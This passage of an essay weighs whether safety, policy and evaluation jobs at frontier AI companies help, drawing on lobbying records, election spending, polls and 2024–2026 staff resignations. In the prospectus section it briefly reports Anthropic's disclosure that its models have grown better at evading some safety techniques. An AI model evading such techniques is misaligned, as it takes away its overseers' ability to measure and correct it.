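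This suspicion fits SB 53 poorly in one way, because the law's main duties apply only to the largest developers, and a start-up can ignore them. But Anthropic already had a framework when it endorsed the bill, so complying would be easier for it than for a large rival without one. A law can be useful and also convenient for the company that supports it, and that company's employees aren't well placed to judge how much each matters.

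Companies can also offer voluntary measures in place of law. In a submission to the White House in March 2025, OpenAI proposed that companies cooperate voluntarily with the federal government and get relief from state AI bills in return. An employee who designed the voluntary part might have improved testing, but the package as a whole would have replaced binding rules with commitments the company could later abandon.

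### SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, was much stronger than SB 53. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. An early version would have created a new state agency and let the attorney general sue a careless developer before anyone had been hurt.

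In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic offered to support the bill if the legislature dropped the agency and most of the enforcement before harm occurred, and relied instead on making companies pay for disasters they had failed to prevent. The legislature dropped the agency and narrowed the attorney general's powers. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic wasn't certain. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that Congress should deal with these risks and that the bill might drive engineers out of California. Google and Meta also opposed it. Newsom vetoed the bill.

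Anthropic's policy staff both helped the bill and diluted it. People worried about extinction lost something important, because the threat of a lawsuit after a catastrophe is a poor deterrent if the catastrophe leaves nobody to sue. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew enough to prescribe good safety practices, and that regulators might enforce bad ones. The amendments won the bill a lukewarm recommendation from a frontier company, which might have mattered to an undecided governor, but the weakened bill failed anyway.

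More than 100 current and former employees of frontier companies, some of which opposed the bill, signed a letter asking Newsom to approve it. They were free to disagree with their employers in public but didn't change their employers' positions.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat a company as complying with California's rules if it had signed the European code or a testing agreement with the federal government. Once SB 53 was law, OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government". Matsui (2025), a California congresswoman, quoted this in a letter against overriding state laws and took such remarks as a sign that the leading companies agreed with the law's direction. I think Anthropic's endorsement is much better evidence of this than OpenAI's statement, because a company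 risks nothing by praising a law that has already passed.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who then led its policy work, said publicly that the bill looked too broad and might hurt smaller companies, though Anthropic took no formal position. The technology industry lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, who obtained changes that brought the act close to SB 53. The changes removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result. The public record doesn't show which company asked for which change, or whether anyone on a policy team argued for keeping the ban.

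In all three cases, the companies were more willing to accept rules about disclosure than rules that would let a government stop a release or punish a developer before a disaster. Anthropic's November 2026 request for a government power to block dangerous models was therefore a real shift. Its policy staff may have argued for this for years, or may have first learned of it when Amodei drafted it.

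### The European code

The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on companies that sell general-purpose models, and the code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a recognised way to meet those duties. Its safety chapter is for developers of the most capable models, who agree to write a safety framework, assess risks such as help with biological weapons and loss of control, and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, though Google said it was still concerned that the rules could slow AI in Europe. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, saying that the code went beyond the act.

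Companies influenced these rules before they signed the code. According to TIME, OpenAI privately told European officials in 2022 that general-purpose systems like GPT-3 were not inherently high-risk, while the AI Act's drafters were considering stricter rules for them. Model providers also got dedicated workshops with the experts writing the code, which the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory criticised as privileged access. The workshops had a legitimate purpose too, since the experts needed to know how companies run their tests. The knowledge that makes policy staff valuable is hard to separate here from their conflict of interest, because the same people bring both.

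### Attempts to override state laws

The most important dispute in US AI policy has been whether federal law should override state AI laws. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued against the ban in the New York Times and asked for a national transparency rule, and the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The margin was so wide that the ban would surely have failed without Anthropic. According to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, OpenAI, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed state regulation, arguing that a patchwork of laws would be hard to comply with. Congress left a similar override out of its defence bill that December, but Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state laws.

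In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would address catastrophic risks and bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. A campaigner told Gizmodo that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and requires less of the companies than some existing state laws.

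According to LawAI, a legal research group, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat willing to support an override, and Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities motivated her to back the bill. If that's right, news of what an Anthropic model could do moved the negotiations more than any lobbyist's argument. Policy staff may have briefed her on the model's abilities, but a government institute's tests could have supplied similar evidence.

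By September, Senate negotiators were drafting a stronger bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. It would also override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests and hadn't published any text. One of Reuters' four sources was a lobbyist involved in the talks, so at least some lobbyists could comment on wording the public hadn't seen. A policy employee in that position might be able to keep a good clause in the bill, or get one removed without the public noticing.

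The negotiations may go differently in the next Congress because Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive, though a federal standard is also possible.

### Lobbying and election spending

Companies' spending on lobbyists has grown along with the threat of regulation. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (Project On Government Oversight, 2026) finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 23 percent more than in the previous quarter and 61 percent more than a year earlier. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

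Anthropic spent a record $1.97 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, compared with $1.2 million for OpenAI, according to Issue One, a group that campaigns against money in politics. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that the company spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Its lobbyists worked on military procurement, health care and funding for an Energy Department science programme as well as on AI safety. Someone who joins to argue for safety laws may therefore be on the same team as people who want government contracts, and have to share a limited number of meetings with officials.

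Election spending is much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups linked to the industry. The biggest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who gave as individuals. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

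The two networks clashed most expensively over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters rejected regulation. But other state legislators now know that writing an AI bill can attract millions of dollars in ads against them.

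Anthropic gave $40 million in two donations to Public First Action, a nonprofit in the Public First network. That is more than 11 times what it spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections. The condition has limited effect, because a gift that pays for a group's other work lets the group spend more of its other donors' money on candidates.

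These sums make a policy employee's position harder to assess. An OpenAI employee might sincerely help a legislator improve a safety bill while the company's president helps to fund a campaign against a legislator who wrote one. The employee's sincerity would make the company look more open to regulation than its president's donations suggest. This problem is smaller at Anthropic, where the donations are roughly consistent with the company's public arguments. Policy staff at both companies probably had little say over the donations.

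### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In a dispute with the Defense Department, Anthropic defended two restrictions on the use of Claude despite serious consequences. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still banned the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that it accept "all lawful uses" within three days. Anthropic refused, and in March the department declared Claude a supply chain risk and ordered its removal within 180 days.

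Anthropic sued, and the courts split. In August, a district judge found that the government had wanted to make an example of the company for criticising it. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that on September 25 an appeals court voted two to one to uphold the department's exclusion of Claude under a different legal authority. The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge wrote that the law didn't treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as that kind of risk. The August ruling remained in effect, and Anthropic said it was considering further review.

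The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic's stated limits aren't only for show, but weaker evidence about policy jobs. Hegseth made his demand to Amodei in person, and nothing public shows whether the policy team wrote the restrictions, defended them or advised giving in. The dispute also concerned two military uses, not the catastrophic risks that bring many people to these jobs. If the appeals ruling stands, any company that restricts what the government may do with its model risks the same treatment, which gives executives at other companies a reason to overrule policy staff who propose such limits.

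### What former staff have said

The best-known accounts by people who left policy jobs come from former OpenAI staff. Miles Brundage spent six years there, ending as its senior adviser on preparing for advanced AI, and resigned in October 2024. He wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on every subject that mattered to him. He also wanted to be less biased, since it is hard to be impartial about your employer. But he thought it reasonable for a company to set some limits on publishing, and said he had helped to write OpenAI's.

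Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in May 2024, said she had raised concerns about its decision-making, transparency and enforcement of its own policies. In December 2025, WIRED reported that the economist Tom Cunningham had told colleagues when he left OpenAI that his team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to staff that the company was an actor in the world as well as a research institution, and should build solutions to hard problems, not only publish on them. Kwon's reply fairly describes a company's interests and largely confirms Cunningham's point.

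People still employed there have been more guarded. In October 2025, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, revealed that OpenAI had subpoenaed his private messages about SB 53, which Encode had supported. OpenAI said the subpoena was part of its legal fight with Elon Musk. Joshua Achiam, who led work on OpenAI's mission, publicly criticised the company's conduct and said that doing so was "possibly a risk to my whole career". OpenAI didn't fire him, but employees who think mild criticism is that risky will usually keep quiet.

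There are few of these accounts, and they include little about Anthropic or Google DeepMind. But until May 2024, OpenAI put financial pressure on departing staff to sign the non-disparagement agreements mentioned earlier, which also banned them from disclosing that the agreements existed. Some people who left in earlier years may therefore have kept quiet for financial reasons.

### Telling the employee's effect from the company's

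Outsiders can see a company's position on a bill, but rarely who argued for it inside. US lobbying reports list the bills and topics a company worked on and how much it spent, but they don't have to state which side it took. Joint letters and resignations reveal some disagreements, but when policy staff win an argument, outsiders see almost no evidence of it, because the company adopts a better position under its own name.

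This matters because most of the good a policy employee can do comes from changing the company's position. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frontier company's support raises a good bill's chance of passing by 5 percentage points and its opposition lowers it by 5. A lobbyist who is 10 percent more effective than the next candidate shifts the chance by another half a point in the direction the company wants. If the company supports six of ten good bills and opposes four, the lobbyist's extra skill adds 3 points and subtracts 2, for a net gain of 1 point across the ten bills. If the company opposes six and supports four, the same skill does net harm. But an employee who turns the company's opposition into support on a single bill raises that bill's chance by 10 points. At the rate of 1 point per ten bills, the lobbyist's extra skill would take 100 bills to add as much.

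A junior lobbyist will rarely get that chance. Anthropic's chief executive helped settle its position on SB 1047 and the military contract, and a company can easily replace a lobbyist who won't defend its line. A senior adviser whom executives consult before deciding has a much better chance of doing good. So does someone who drafts the framework, because each new version is public and anyone can compare it with the last. Researchers can also leave evidence if, like Carlsmith, they are free to publish under their own names and contradict their employer.

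## Whether safety staff make outsiders trust the company more

Staff who never speak for their company can still do harm by lending it legitimacy, but only if outsiders notice that the company employs them, trust it more for that reason, and act on that trust, perhaps by opposing a safety bill, buying the product, investing or taking a job. Those outsiders would also have to act better if they trusted the company less. A customer who loses faith in Anthropic and switches to OpenAI, for example, doesn't slow the race.

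### Departments kept for show

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often set up departments and procedures because outsiders expect them, whether or not they help with the work. These make it easier to raise money and avoid awkward questions. If a department's rules would get in the way of the real work, managers keep the two separate, and the work carries on as before. Sociologists call this decoupling. Managers don't have to be cynical to do this. Meyer and Rowan thought decoupling depended on people assuming that everyone else was acting in good faith, and so not checking.

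Decoupling is hardest to detect where results are hard to measure. This is a reason to expect more of it in evaluation than in security. A theft may expose an ineffective security team, but a test that misses a danger looks the same as a test of a harmless model.

Interviews with ethics staff at technology companies have found that they had less power than their titles suggested. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* found that people could lose a promotion for stalling a launch, and that frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships ethics staff relied on. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) describes people responsible for ethics in Silicon Valley who had to work within their employers' existing beliefs, including faith in markets and in technical fixes. These findings probably apply best to evaluators, who also have to persuade product managers to wait, and less well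 to security staff, whose work executives want for commercial reasons. They don't show whether outsiders were misled about how much power ethics staff had.

In a 1995 review, the sociologist Mark Suchman defined legitimacy as a general perception that an organisation's actions are desirable or proper by the standards of its society. Legitimacy can rest on an audience's interests, on its moral judgement, or on the habit of taking an organisation for granted. A business that buys Claude because it expects fewer embarrassing errors is following its interests, and a recruit who prefers Anthropic to OpenAI on principle is making a moral judgement. People who fear extinction have the most reason to worry about habit. A company with a security department, a compliance manager and lobbyists looks like any other large company, and few people ask whether large companies should be allowed to keep operating.

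In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. He thinks Anthropic claims a grand mission in it but otherwise tries to sound like a normal company, playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

### When a safety team is evidence of care

A safety team should make outsiders trust a company much more only if careless companies are much less likely to have one. Suppose half of all AI companies are careful, and that 95 percent of the careful ones and 90 percent of the careless ones have safety teams. Learning that a company has a safety team should raise an outsider's estimate that it is careful from 50 percent to only 51 percent.

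For the team to be better evidence that a company is careful, it has to cost careless companies more than careful ones, and salaries don't. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a team of 100 costs $40 million a year and that looking careful brings in $200 million. Then both kinds of company will hire the team.

Now suppose that staff are free to resign and describe what they saw, and that a damaging resignation costs the company $1 billion. If the chance of one each year is 5 percent at the careful company and 50 percent at the careless one, the team's total cost is $90 million for the careful company and $540 million for the careless one. Only the careful company gains from having the team, so outsiders can learn something from seeing that a company has one. But if a resignation costs only $100 million, the careless company's total falls to $90 million, and it hires the team too.

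Evaluators who can publish bad results are better evidence that a company is careful than security engineers are, because even a reckless company wants security engineers. A team of lobbyists is no evidence of care at all. An outsider who reasoned this way would give companies very little credit for most of their safety hiring, so the objection that this hiring lends companies legitimacy depends mainly on outsiders reading too much into it.

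### What the public notices

Many Americans know too little about these companies to be reassured by their staff. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 90 percent of adults had heard of ChatGPT but only 51 percent had heard of Claude. In the same survey, as reported in *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), Verasight asked people whether they trusted Anthropic or the US government more to judge a model's safety. Fifty-six percent said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, 30 percent chose the government and 14 percent chose Anthropic.

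Trust in AI companies is also low. The Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February, and 59 percent distrusted companies to handle AI responsibly, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 31 percent in 2025 to 27 percent in 2026, and from 30 to 20 percent among adults under 30. Gallup asked about businesses in general, but Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) asked about AI companies specifically and found that people who distrusted them outnumbered those who trusted them by 14 percentage points. The gap was 18 points for large technology companies, so safety work has earned AI companies a small advantage at most.

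The Washington Times (2026) reports that Anthropic came 15th and its main rival, OpenAI, came 68th in a May ranking of the reputations of 100 highly visible companies. This is the best sign that a reputation for caution impresses the public, but the gap has other explanations. Anthropic had refused the Defense Department's terms earlier that year, which some people will have admired, and OpenAI had lost goodwill by moving away from its nonprofit origins.

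People still want regulation, whatever trust the companies have earned. Verasight found that 89 percent supported making companies publish safety-test results and 80 percent supported letting the federal government block a risky system. Only 9 percent thought the rules AI companies propose are mainly meant to protect the public, while 43 percent thought they are mainly meant to benefit the companies. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent in a September poll thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly.

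Critics could reply that agreeing with a pollster is easy, and that reassurance works by making people care less about the subject. That's plausible, and polls like these wouldn't detect it. Pew also found that 67 percent of Americans distrusted the government to regulate AI well, and voters who doubt the regulator may be content to leave the matter to a company full of experts. But when Verasight asked who should have the final say in disputes about safety, 49 percent chose the government and 16 percent chose the companies. If Congress doesn't give the government power to block dangerous models, too much public trust in the companies probably won't be the main reason.

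### Experiments on voluntary measures

Polls can't show what people would think if the companies had no safety staff. Experiments come closer, because researchers choose at random what each participant is told. The most relevant one is *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018), which tested whether companies can head off environmental regulation by taking voluntary measures. The researchers told voters, environmental activists and government officials about programmes in which companies voluntarily reduced environmental harm, then measured how much regulation each group wanted. The materials covered six issues and included both deep and shallow versions.

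Malhotra and colleagues report that fairly modest programmes made citizens, activists and politicians less inclined to seek stricter rules, but only when nearly every company in the industry took part. In a 2019 article for Stanford's business school, Malhotra suggested that companies may adopt such programmes to persuade these groups that costly regulation is unnecessary.

This supports the critics, because activists and officials know more than most voters and were still reassured by modest measures. If legislators respond the same way to AI safety frameworks, companies could avoid strict laws by doing rather little.

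The finding about participation suggests that one careful company among careless ones won't reduce the demand for regulation much. But if its rivals copy its practices, which supporters of Anthropic's "race to the top" count as success, the whole industry will look as though it is dealing with the problem, and demand for regulation could fall further. The 16 companies that promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks may have come close to creating that impression.

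However, companies' own frameworks became the model for California's law. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) sets out the rival hypothesis that when companies adopt a practice such as cage-free eggs, public support for requiring it by law may rise instead of falling. A practice that companies already follow is harder to dismiss as unworkable. Voluntary frameworks could make a disclosure law easier to pass while also making a power to block releases seem less urgent. The weak laws that California and New York passed fit this pattern, though industry lobbying explains them at least as well.

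The environmental experiments also differ from the choice an applicant faces. Participants had just read about a programme, whereas a senator hears about AI companies from many people who disagree. And one more security engineer doesn't change how many companies take part in a programme, so the results are stronger evidence against industry-wide pledges than against taking a job.

Nobody appears to have tested whether telling people about an AI company's safety staff changes how much regulation they want. The closest experiment on AI is in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which concerns the welfare of AI systems. Participants imagined working at a company whose most advanced model had feelings. The researchers told some of them that the company had safeguards to prevent the model from suffering, others that it had none, and the rest nothing about safeguards. Participants then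 answered on a scale between support and opposition.

| What members of the public heard | Participants | Answered on the opposed side |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about safeguards | 250 | 34% |
| The company had safeguards | 260 | 30% |
| The company had no safeguards | 258 | 60% |

Hearing about safeguards made much less difference than hearing that there were none. The four-point gap in the first case could easily be chance in groups of this size, while the effect in the second was large. People apparently assumed that the company had some protections unless told otherwise. If the same is true of public safety, a company gains little trust by announcing a new safeguards team but could lose a lot if people learn that the team has no power. This is only a hint, though, because protecting a model from suffering is very different from protecting the public.

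Surveys don't settle whether people who trust AI companies want less regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulating AI. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), the result depended on whether the analysis accounted for how risky people thought AI was. This could happen if trust reduces support for regulation by making AI seem less dangerous, because comparing only people who see the same amount of danger would hide that effect. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* also measured perceived risk, so it may have missed the effect for this reason.

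Respondents in the same study compared invented systems of regulation whose features varied randomly. On average they preferred government authority to private authority, but Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms, and people in India and South Africa showed no significant preference. A company's safety reputation could therefore matter more in some countries than American polls suggest.

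### Customers, investors and recruits

Business customers seem to act on a reputation for safety. Amodei told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic's emphasis on safety had reassured corporate buyers that its models were less risky than competitors'. Kahn, in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, also credits this emphasis with helping the company win over big business. Amodei has an interest in saying this, but it is plausible, since a bank, for example, will pay for a model that is less likely to leak its data or do something embarrassing.

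The bank's trust may be well founded even if the company is taking unacceptable risks with everyone's lives, because the bank is judging the product, not the company's plan for superintelligence. But the revenue still pays for the next model. How much this speeds up the race depends on what the bank would have done otherwise. If it would have bought from OpenAI, safety staff mainly helped Anthropic take business from a competitor, and whether that's good depends on which company you would rather see ahead. If it would have waited, the safety staff's reputation brought new money into the race.

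Investors also care about Anthropic's safety reputation. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* called safety central to its brand and warned that an accident could damage business customers' trust and bring lawsuits and tighter regulation. The cover pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describe the company's legal structure as consistent with its commitment to AI safety. The company has to balance stockholders' financial interests against developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

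Anthropic spends about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in its S-1 on threats to its business, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The company warns that advanced AI could pose existential risks and acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern. It says its fight with the Defense Department could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, because customers might delay buying or demand extra contractual protections. It also tells investors that its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, so its ability to measure their alignment may decline.

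SiliconANGLE reports that after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, the investor Azeem Azhar said an honest company would have to list extinction as a risk in its prospectus. Anthropic did list it, but this wasn't a very demanding test of honesty. Companies disclose risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by disappointed shareholders, so including a frank warning can cost less than leaving it out. The prospectus shows that Anthropic considers its reputation valuable and easy to damage, but not how much of that reputation comes from its safety staff. Nolan reports that Anthropic also lists Amodei's personal reputation among the risks, and the chief executive surely affects the company's image more than any analyst does.

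Recruits are the most likely of these audiences to notice one ordinary hire. An engineer considering an offer will often ask friends who work at the company, and may be reassured that someone they respect joined. If the recruit then trains models there instead of working elsewhere, the legitimacy the friend lent the company has helped speed up the race. This is the most plausible way for an unknown security engineer's reputation to do harm, and the easiest to prevent, because the security engineer can tell friends frankly what the company is like.

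### What followed the OpenAI departures of 2024

If safety staff lend a company credibility, their leaving should reduce it. In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and set up a board committee on safety and security. In June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published a letter asking companies to let staff criticise them over risks. After reports about the non-disparagement agreements described earlier, OpenAI released most former employees from them.

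The departures therefore changed how OpenAI treated people who leave, but they didn't noticeably hurt it commercially. In October 2024, investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion, compared with a little over $80 billion early that year. They might have valued it even higher if Leike had stayed, but nothing suggests that his resignation did much damage to the company's credibility with investors. In terms of the earlier example, the resignations did so little harm that a careless company could risk employing people who might resign.

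Within weeks, Leike joined Anthropic to lead alignment research. When a safety researcher moves to a competitor, the competitor gains the credibility that the former employer loses. That gives companies some reason to treat safety staff well, but a critic who thinks no frontier company deserves trust will see little gain.

### The resignations of 2026

Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, describes researchers leaving both OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026. The best known was Mrinank Sharma, whose work on safeguards makes the case unusually relevant to the four roles. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares how many people saw the announcements:

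| Who left | Company and date | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | about 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | more than 100 million within days |

Coxon reached about a hundred times as many people as Sharma, the head of a safeguards team, even though Coxon worked on training models and had been at Anthropic for only four months. A safety job clearly didn't determine the size of the audience. Coxon's message was blunter than Sharma's, which Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* describes as full of poetry. Lichtenberg puts more weight on timing. By September, most Americans opposed new data centres near them, so the public was ready to hear bad news about AI. Chance may have helped too, since people copy each other and a post that gets early attention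 can spread far more widely than an identical post that doesn't. Lichtenberg points out that true and false warnings can both spread this way, so Coxon's reach isn't evidence that he was right.

Within about 48 hours, Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Leike's and Sharma's departures had produced no comparable reaction from politicians.

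Safety researchers who stayed at Anthropic probably made Coxon's warning about the company more believable by using their standing to support it. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, joined Evan Hubinger in backing Coxon and wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". If everyone who shared Coxon's fears had stayed away from Anthropic, nobody inside could have confirmed what he said.

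Such warnings don't always damage a company. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that some critics think the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that favours them. To those critics, an employee who says the product could kill everyone is advertising how powerful it is. Coxon had an unusually good answer. He told Mills that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation, though he still had equity in OpenAI. Giving up money makes a warning more convincing because someone who didn't believe it would be much less likely to do so.

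### What leavers can't say

Even people who are free to criticise a former employer are usually bound by a confidentiality agreement, so they can say they are frightened but may be unable to describe the test result that caused their fear.

This may be one reason public resignations, like Sharma's, tend to be vague. *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (LampLighter, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who worked on safety at OpenAI, left in October 2026 because he thought the company wasn't taking enough care. Coxon told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but that pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners. He could have made that prediction about incentives without working at Anthropic.

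Vague warnings make it hard for outsiders to tell a company that has broken specific promises from one whose staff dislike the whole race. If both companies get similar resignation letters, a public departure no longer hurts the careless company much more than the other, and having safety staff stops being evidence of care. Confidentiality therefore especially protects careless companies, even when every company uses the same terms. Some confidentiality is still necessary, because a detailed account of a model's dangerous abilities might help an attacker or a competitor.

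California's SB 53 partly solves this problem. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. Evaluators and many security and safeguards staff are likely to qualify, but an engineer who only trains models may not. They can tell officials details that a former employee couldn't safely post online. But the law doesn't give staff the same protection for going to the press, so voters and customers may never hear about the problem.

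### A cost or a check

Whether safety staff are a check on a careless company depends largely on how many of them would speak up. Suppose that each year a safety employee stays adds one unit of undeserved trust in the company, and that a public resignation removes ten. Over three years the employee adds three units, so they need more than a 30 percent chance of resigning publicly to reduce undeserved trust on average. Most people who leave a job never explain why in public, so probably few employees have that high a chance. If an unknown analyst adds almost no undeserved trust, though, there is little for a resignation to offset.

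Resigning also ends the useful work the person was doing. A security engineer who quits in protest may embarrass the company but also leave its model weights less well protected. Hubinger and Marks spoke out without resigning, so they kept doing their work and could speak out again. Staff can do this only at a company that tolerates it. Staff at OpenAI may have learned to keep quiet after its disputed dismissal of three safety researchers, in which case outsiders shouldn't mistake their silence for satisfaction.

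Before accepting an offer, an applicant can make it easier to criticize the company or quit later by reading the confidentiality and exit terms, refusing any ban on criticism, and keeping enough savings to leave before shares vest. Telling a few people outside the company what would make the applicant resign, such as a release over the evaluators' objections, would also help, because they could ask why if that happened and the employee stayed.
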